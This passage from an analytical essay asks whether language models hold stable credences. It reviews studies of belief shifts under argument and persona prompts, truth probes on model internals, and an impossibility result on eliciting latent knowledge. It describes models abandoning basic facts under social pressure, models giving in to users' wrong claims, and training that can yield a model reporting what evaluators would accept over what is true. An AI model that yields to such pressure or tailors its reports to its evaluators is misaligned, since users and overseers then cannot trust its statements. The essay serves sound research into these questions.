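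| GLM-5.2, task | +70 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

In conversation, Claude Fable 5's answer to a neutral user is a good guide to what it will tell other users, while GLM-5.2's is a poor guide unless one also knows what each user thinks. The tasks are harder to interpret, because a text written on request may express more confidence than the model would if asked directly. Botas and colleagues measure what a reply conveys to a reader and make no claim about an internal state.

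The exact scores depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's +1 probably combines a small positive score with a small negative one. The ranking of models barely changed. The study covers only single messages in English.

### Argument, reading and pressure

Longer conversations can move a model much further from its plain answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question in an empty context, gave them something to do, and then asked again. In some trials, another model debated the model or tried to persuade it for ten rounds, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In other trials, a model read political works of up to 80,000 words or did research online,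 then answered 51 questions about policy. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Chance could account for some of these changes. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.75 each time will contradict itself in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs of answers, even if it reads nothing between them. But this kind of randomness can't produce an expected rate above 50%, so it can't explain GPT-5's 72.7%. Stated positions also tended to move towards the politics of the text the model had read, which random changes wouldn't do.

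Geng and colleagues tested whether the information in the texts caused these shifts. For a selection of texts and questions, they masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time without masking and 83% to 90% of the time with it. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than particular facts. But the case made in a long political book takes up more than 200 sentences, so the model may still have been responding to arguments left unmasked.

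The models' actions changed as well. In tasks where the choice of a tool or action implied a position, GPT-5's choices shifted 40.6% of the time after a debate. This is some evidence that the debates changed more than what the models said, although statements and actions didn't always shift by the same amount.

The experiment shows that an answer from an empty context can be out of date by the end of a long session. The first answer could still have been the model's own, just as a person who changes their mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument did hold the earlier opinion.

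Giving up a basic fact without any evidence against it is harder to excuse. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged 16 models on five such facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat. In conversations of up to 20 turns, they told the model that it was only repeating its training data, appealed to friendship, and used its earlier concessions against it. Every model endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment in at least one conversation. The eight models tested in February 2026 generally held out longer than the eight from October 2025. Some models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to arguments that they couldn't really know anything.

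Sokol and colleagues counted a fact as abandoned if the model gave way in any one of five runs, and they don't report how often it did. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. Some of their prompts, such as a demand to state the falsehood plainly as "our shared ground", practically dictated the reply. They excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they accept that a model could be going along with the user without saying so. Ren and colleagues' definition of belief excludes answers given under this sort of pressure. It would be stronger evidence if a model that had just called the Earth flat also planned a flight on that assumption.

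### Tasks, conversations and roles

These experiments vary the kind of answer, the wording of instructions, the user's opinion and the preceding conversation. None of them gives the model a role like the sceptical fact-checker and then tests whether its plain answer still predicts its decisions. Geng and colleagues deliberately avoided personas. The Werewolf prompts present the game from one player's position, but that position is the same for all 16 answers.

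The figure of over 90% therefore applies to changes of task, probably with the assistant persona answering throughout. It doesn't directly apply to the gap between 0.75 and 0.40 in the running example. The conversation experiments are more relevant, but they mostly measure how far answers move and don't use the first answer to predict the later ones.

### A good instrument and a privileged context

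Suppose someone tested roles and found that plain answers predicted the fact-checker's answers almost perfectly. That could happen even if the two always disagreed. When the plain answer is 0.75 and the fact-checker's is 0.40, the role lowers the log-odds from 1.10 to −0.41, a drop of about 1.50. If the drop were the same for every proposition, a plain answer of 0.90 would predict 0.67 from the fact-checker. Adding 1.50 to the fact-checker's log-odds would likewise recover the plain answer. Each context would predict the other equally well, so prediction alone couldn't show which one gave the model's own credence.

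One context can be the best place to measure a state that many contexts share, but that context need not be what makes the state the model's own. Doctors often take a temperature under the tongue because it tracks the temperature deeper in the body. If a patient has just drunk hot tea and the reading there is 39°C, but every other method gives 37°C, the doctor will conclude that the 39°C reading is wrong.

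If a plain question is an instrument in this sense, it can be wrong too. If it gives 0.75 while the model's other answers and decisions all fit a credence of 0.55, the 0.75 is a measurement error. On Hofweber and colleagues' assent formula, however, the credence is 0.75 by definition, so the other answers can't show that figure to be wrong.

Smolin and Wilder's results support treating the plain question as a measuring instrument. They infer z from many answers and then find that, for strong models, one reported number is a good substitute for the rest. This doesn't give that number special standing. If the other answers point to the same credence, nobody needs to privilege one context over the others. If they point to different credences in no regular way, the plain answer doesn't predict them, so prediction is no longer a reason to privilege it.

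A defender could propose that the privileged context is the one that best predicts the model's behaviour across all the others. The result would depend on which contexts count and how often each occurs. If most of a developer's products used the fact-checker prompt, 0.40 would predict the model's behaviour better than 0.75. Under this proposal, launching a different product could change the model's own credence in p without any change to its weights.

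## Whether anything inside the model stays fixed when the context changes

A model's answers alone may not show whether its own credence in p is 0.75 or 0.40, but its internal activity might. A defender can argue that the model has a view separate from the roles it plays if a probe's reading for p stays steady while the answer changes, but not if the reading changes too. Several teams have run such tests, and their results conflict.

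### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false and record the list at one layer, usually for the last token. They then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups, most often

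$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here x is the list of numbers, w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and a statement scores higher the further the model's internal state for that statement lies along this direction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the probe never receives the statement itself, so any success must come from information in the model's activity.

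The probe's score isn't a credence just because it lies between 0 and 1. If w · x + b is 1.10, the score is 0.75. Doubling the weights and the constant raises it to 0.90, although the model's state is the same and the probe still classifies every statement the same way. When a direction separates the training statements perfectly, larger weights always fit the labels better, so the scores would approach 0 and 1 without a penalty on large weights.

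Researchers can calibrate the scores. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad do this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) for a probe that also has a "neither" category. But calibration matches the scores to how often the statements are true, not to the model's confidence. If a model had a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 similar statements, of which 70 were true, a calibrated probe that couldn't tell the statements apart would give each a score of 0.70. That is a sensible estimate of the probability that each statement is true, but it hides the model's overconfidence.

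### Role-play that barely moves the reading

A test of role-play needs claims that the model normally treats as false but that its character would believe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They matched these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the model treats them should reflect the character rather than whether the claims are true.

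They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers hinted at the character without a name.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, and then on the character's reflections about itself.

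For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, using material such as bad medical advice.

The probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They also tested behaviour by making the model assert a false claim and then telling it that many experts disagreed, or by asking a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

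| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time, but they rarely stood by the character's mistakes. In one exchange, a model playing Darwin asserted that the aether exists. When challenged, it stayed in character but admitted that it was no physicist. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's statements much more than what it represents as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes both.

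The contrast is probably real, but it is smaller than the table shows. The +0.28 comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. These claims moved the most, while claims on neutral topics hardly moved. The +0.12 is also doubtful. The same figure appears elsewhere in the paper as the gap between the two kinds of false claim at layer 30, where the original probe did no better than chance in a check on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe worked, that gap was +0.20.

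More importantly, all three rows involve changes to the weights. Emergent misalignment shows that training can alter a model's representation of truth, but the disagreement about default prompts concerns a model whose weights stay the same. The system prompt and the biographical facts are the relevant cases, and Sturgeon and colleagues report little change there too. Still, under a system prompt, the character's own beliefs scored higher relative to the matched false claims for all 15 characters, and by nearly as much as after fine-tuning.

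The scores are hard to read as credences. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after fine-tuning, up from about 0.38. It would be strange to conclude that Llama was 38% confident in the aether before it was asked to play Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may partly track how plausible or likely a statement is as text.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

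Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a very different result with Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the others. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the probe scored wrong answers as factual and right answers as non-factual.

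This might only show that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate, since the appropriate answer is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which forced the probe to track the facts whether or not the model was supposed to state them. They replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

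The improved probe still sorted answers about basic science correctly, but its readings reversed on questions about the topic of each conversation. The model's behaviour changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling only from 99% to 95% on general facts but from 78% to zero on chakras. When Gemma read an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even though one was about a language model becoming conscious.

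Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows or believes. The quick reversals and the weak effect of the stories fit that reading. But if the probe follows the role, it can't reveal a view the model holds regardless of role. The model may well retain its information about chakras, but this probe didn't find it. The experiment covered only a few conversations, and Gemma's 4B version showed little change.

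### Settled facts and contested claims

A single-sentence instruction can change a probe's reading on a contested claim. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements with an empty system prompt. They then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, without retraining the probes. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

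On ordinary facts, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate without a persona and stayed accurate with one, except for one probe that fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. The researchers also tested 360 statements on 12 disputed topics, such as election integrity and climate change. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median score on the standard kind of probe was 86% with no persona and 98% with the liberal one. With the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% on all three probes. On moral questions, the median for conservative positions ranged across the probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

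The probes' readings weren't neutral under the empty prompt either. With no persona, the probes rated most of the liberal claims as true, which matched the model's tendency to endorse liberal positions in its default answers.

These results suggest that internal readings are steadiest on the propositions for which the choice of context matters least. The evidence on a proposition like p is mixed, so p might behave more like the disputed claims. But the effect on p could be smaller, because a claim can be politically disputed even when the evidence is clear, and a sceptical fact-checker has no party line to follow.

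Part of the conflict may come from where researchers read the model's state. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a statement in the user's turn. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the assistant's "yes" or "no", where the role matters most. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. Their characters also believed long-refuted claims and were described in a few lines of biography, which give a model less material for role-play than a long conversation does.

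### When irrelevant text moves the reading

Some changes in a reading are appropriate, because a model should become more confident in a claim when the context contains evidence for it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tried to separate such changes from mistakes. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter.

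Probes were trained on Llama 2 and OLMo using answers without premises, and premises were then added. On the 7B version of Llama 2, the standard probe gave the answers an average score of 0.50 without premises. Supporting premises raised the average to 0.78 and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24, as they should if the score is a credence.

Then they replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated sentences, and measured the error as

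$$\text{error} = \frac{|\text{score with irrelevant text} - \text{score alone}|}{|\text{score with real premise} - \text{score alone}|}$$

An error of 0 means the irrelevant text had no effect, and an error of 1 means it moved the score as far as the real premise did. The same probe's typical error was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the error for random characters and cut the error for unrelated sentences to 0.58. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance and was unaffected by premises.

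These models are old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant text better. But a probe that reacts to gibberish about as much as to evidence can't show how a role affected the model's credence. If the fact-checker prompt lowered the reading for p by 0.2, an unrelated prompt of the same length might have lowered it as much. A fair test would need to compare the two prompts.

### The context in which researchers train the probe

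A researcher has to choose a context in which to train the probe, and this brings back the problem of privilege. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, make the choice explicit. They train a probe on neutral prompts that present a claim and ask whether it is factually correct. Then a user confidently asserts a wrong answer, and the model has to explain whether the user is right. The gap is

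$$H = T - F$$

where T is the standardised probe score for the true claim in the neutral prompt and F is the standardised score for the model's explanation under pressure. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model "knows" the truth but is saying something else.

When a randomly chosen reply that gave in to the user was compared with one that didn't, the reply that gave in had the larger gap 73% of the time on Gemma 2B, 59% on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% on Qwen3 1.7B. The Qwen result could be due to chance.

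Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the neutral reading is the model's belief, because the method assumes that it is. If the researchers had used a fact-checker prompt as the reference, the same subtraction could have made the plain answer look hypocritical. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned something specific to its template, and that "internal belief" is only a convenient label.

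One remedy is to train the probe in many contexts, keeping each statement's label the same throughout. Lampinen and colleagues tried this on a small scale, but a probe that could handle opposite day still failed in the chakra conversation. Training on enough contexts might produce a direction that never fails on settled facts. But p has no agreed label, so two probes could agree on every settled fact in every context and still give 0.75 and 0.40 for p, and we couldn't use the training data to choose between them.

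### What an internal credence would need

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the state might be tracking another property that coincides with truth on such questions, such as being accepted by scientists or easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a kind of probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% after they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

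The state should be coherent, meaning that it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a claim. A probe that read 0.75 after "Is it the case that p?" and 0.60 after "Is it true that p?" would fail in the same way as the model's answers do. Results from Dies and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. In 12 models, they measured readings for pairs of claims and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The typical adjustment needed to make these readings consistent with each other was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

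They also counted how often a belief stayed above the model's threshold for belief when they added another claim that the model didn't reject. In the typical model, beliefs stayed above it 88% of the time for the locations of cities and 71% for the uses of medicines. Some of the failures may reflect doubt about the added claim, since the method counts that doubt against the belief too. Even so, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than stable ones with similar scores when a user kept challenging them.

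**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a direction whose meaning reverses with the subject counts as two methods. Gemma failed this standard within a single conversation, because the direction kept its meaning for basic science but reversed it for chakras.

The model should use the state when it produces text. For confidence, there is good evidence that it does: Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence signal, and this changed how often the model declined to answer. For truth directions, Schouten and colleagues pushed a premise's internal state towards "false", and the scores of conclusions that followed from the premise fell by at most about ten percentage points. That shows an effect on later internal states, but not on what the model writes.

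None of these standards requires a credence to stay the same across contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should be related, but they mention the usual Bayesian rule, on which a credence changes only in response to evidence. Applied to contexts, the rule gives a further condition. If e(x) is the evidence about p that context x contains, then

$$\text{reading}_x(p) = cr(p \mid e(x))$$

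with the same function cr in every context. The three prompts in the running example contain no evidence about p, so the reading should be the same in all three, perhaps 0.7. If the prompt then quoted a relevant study, the reading should change. A reading that never moved would be as suspicious as one that followed every role.

None of these experiments tests that condition on a proposition for which the evidence is mixed. If no internal state met the condition, Herrmann and Levinstein's approach would give little reason to attribute a single credence to the model. This would not affect the Minimal Assent Connection, which doesn't require any particular internal state.

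### Whether training could make the answers reliable

Developers might avoid the need for probes by training a model to report what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that, under certain assumptions, this training may produce a model that gives the answers its evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. The theorem assumes that developers reward only the model's behaviour, that their training method does not favour any of the models that perform perfectly in training over the others, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

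For example, an engineer might correctly judge every program used in training. A model that reports whether a program works would then earn the same reward as a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers would differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that it is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that reward a model according to its internal states. And it can't settle whether a model has a credence of its own, because it assumes that the model has a single picture of the world and defines an honest answer as the one most probable under that picture, and such an answer needn't reveal a credence.

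The theorem still matters if the reason for trusting the default context is that developers trained the model to answer plain questions well. Even if the model has a single credence in p, rewarding good answers to questions people can check doesn't guarantee that the model's plain answer will report that credence when people can't check whether p is true.
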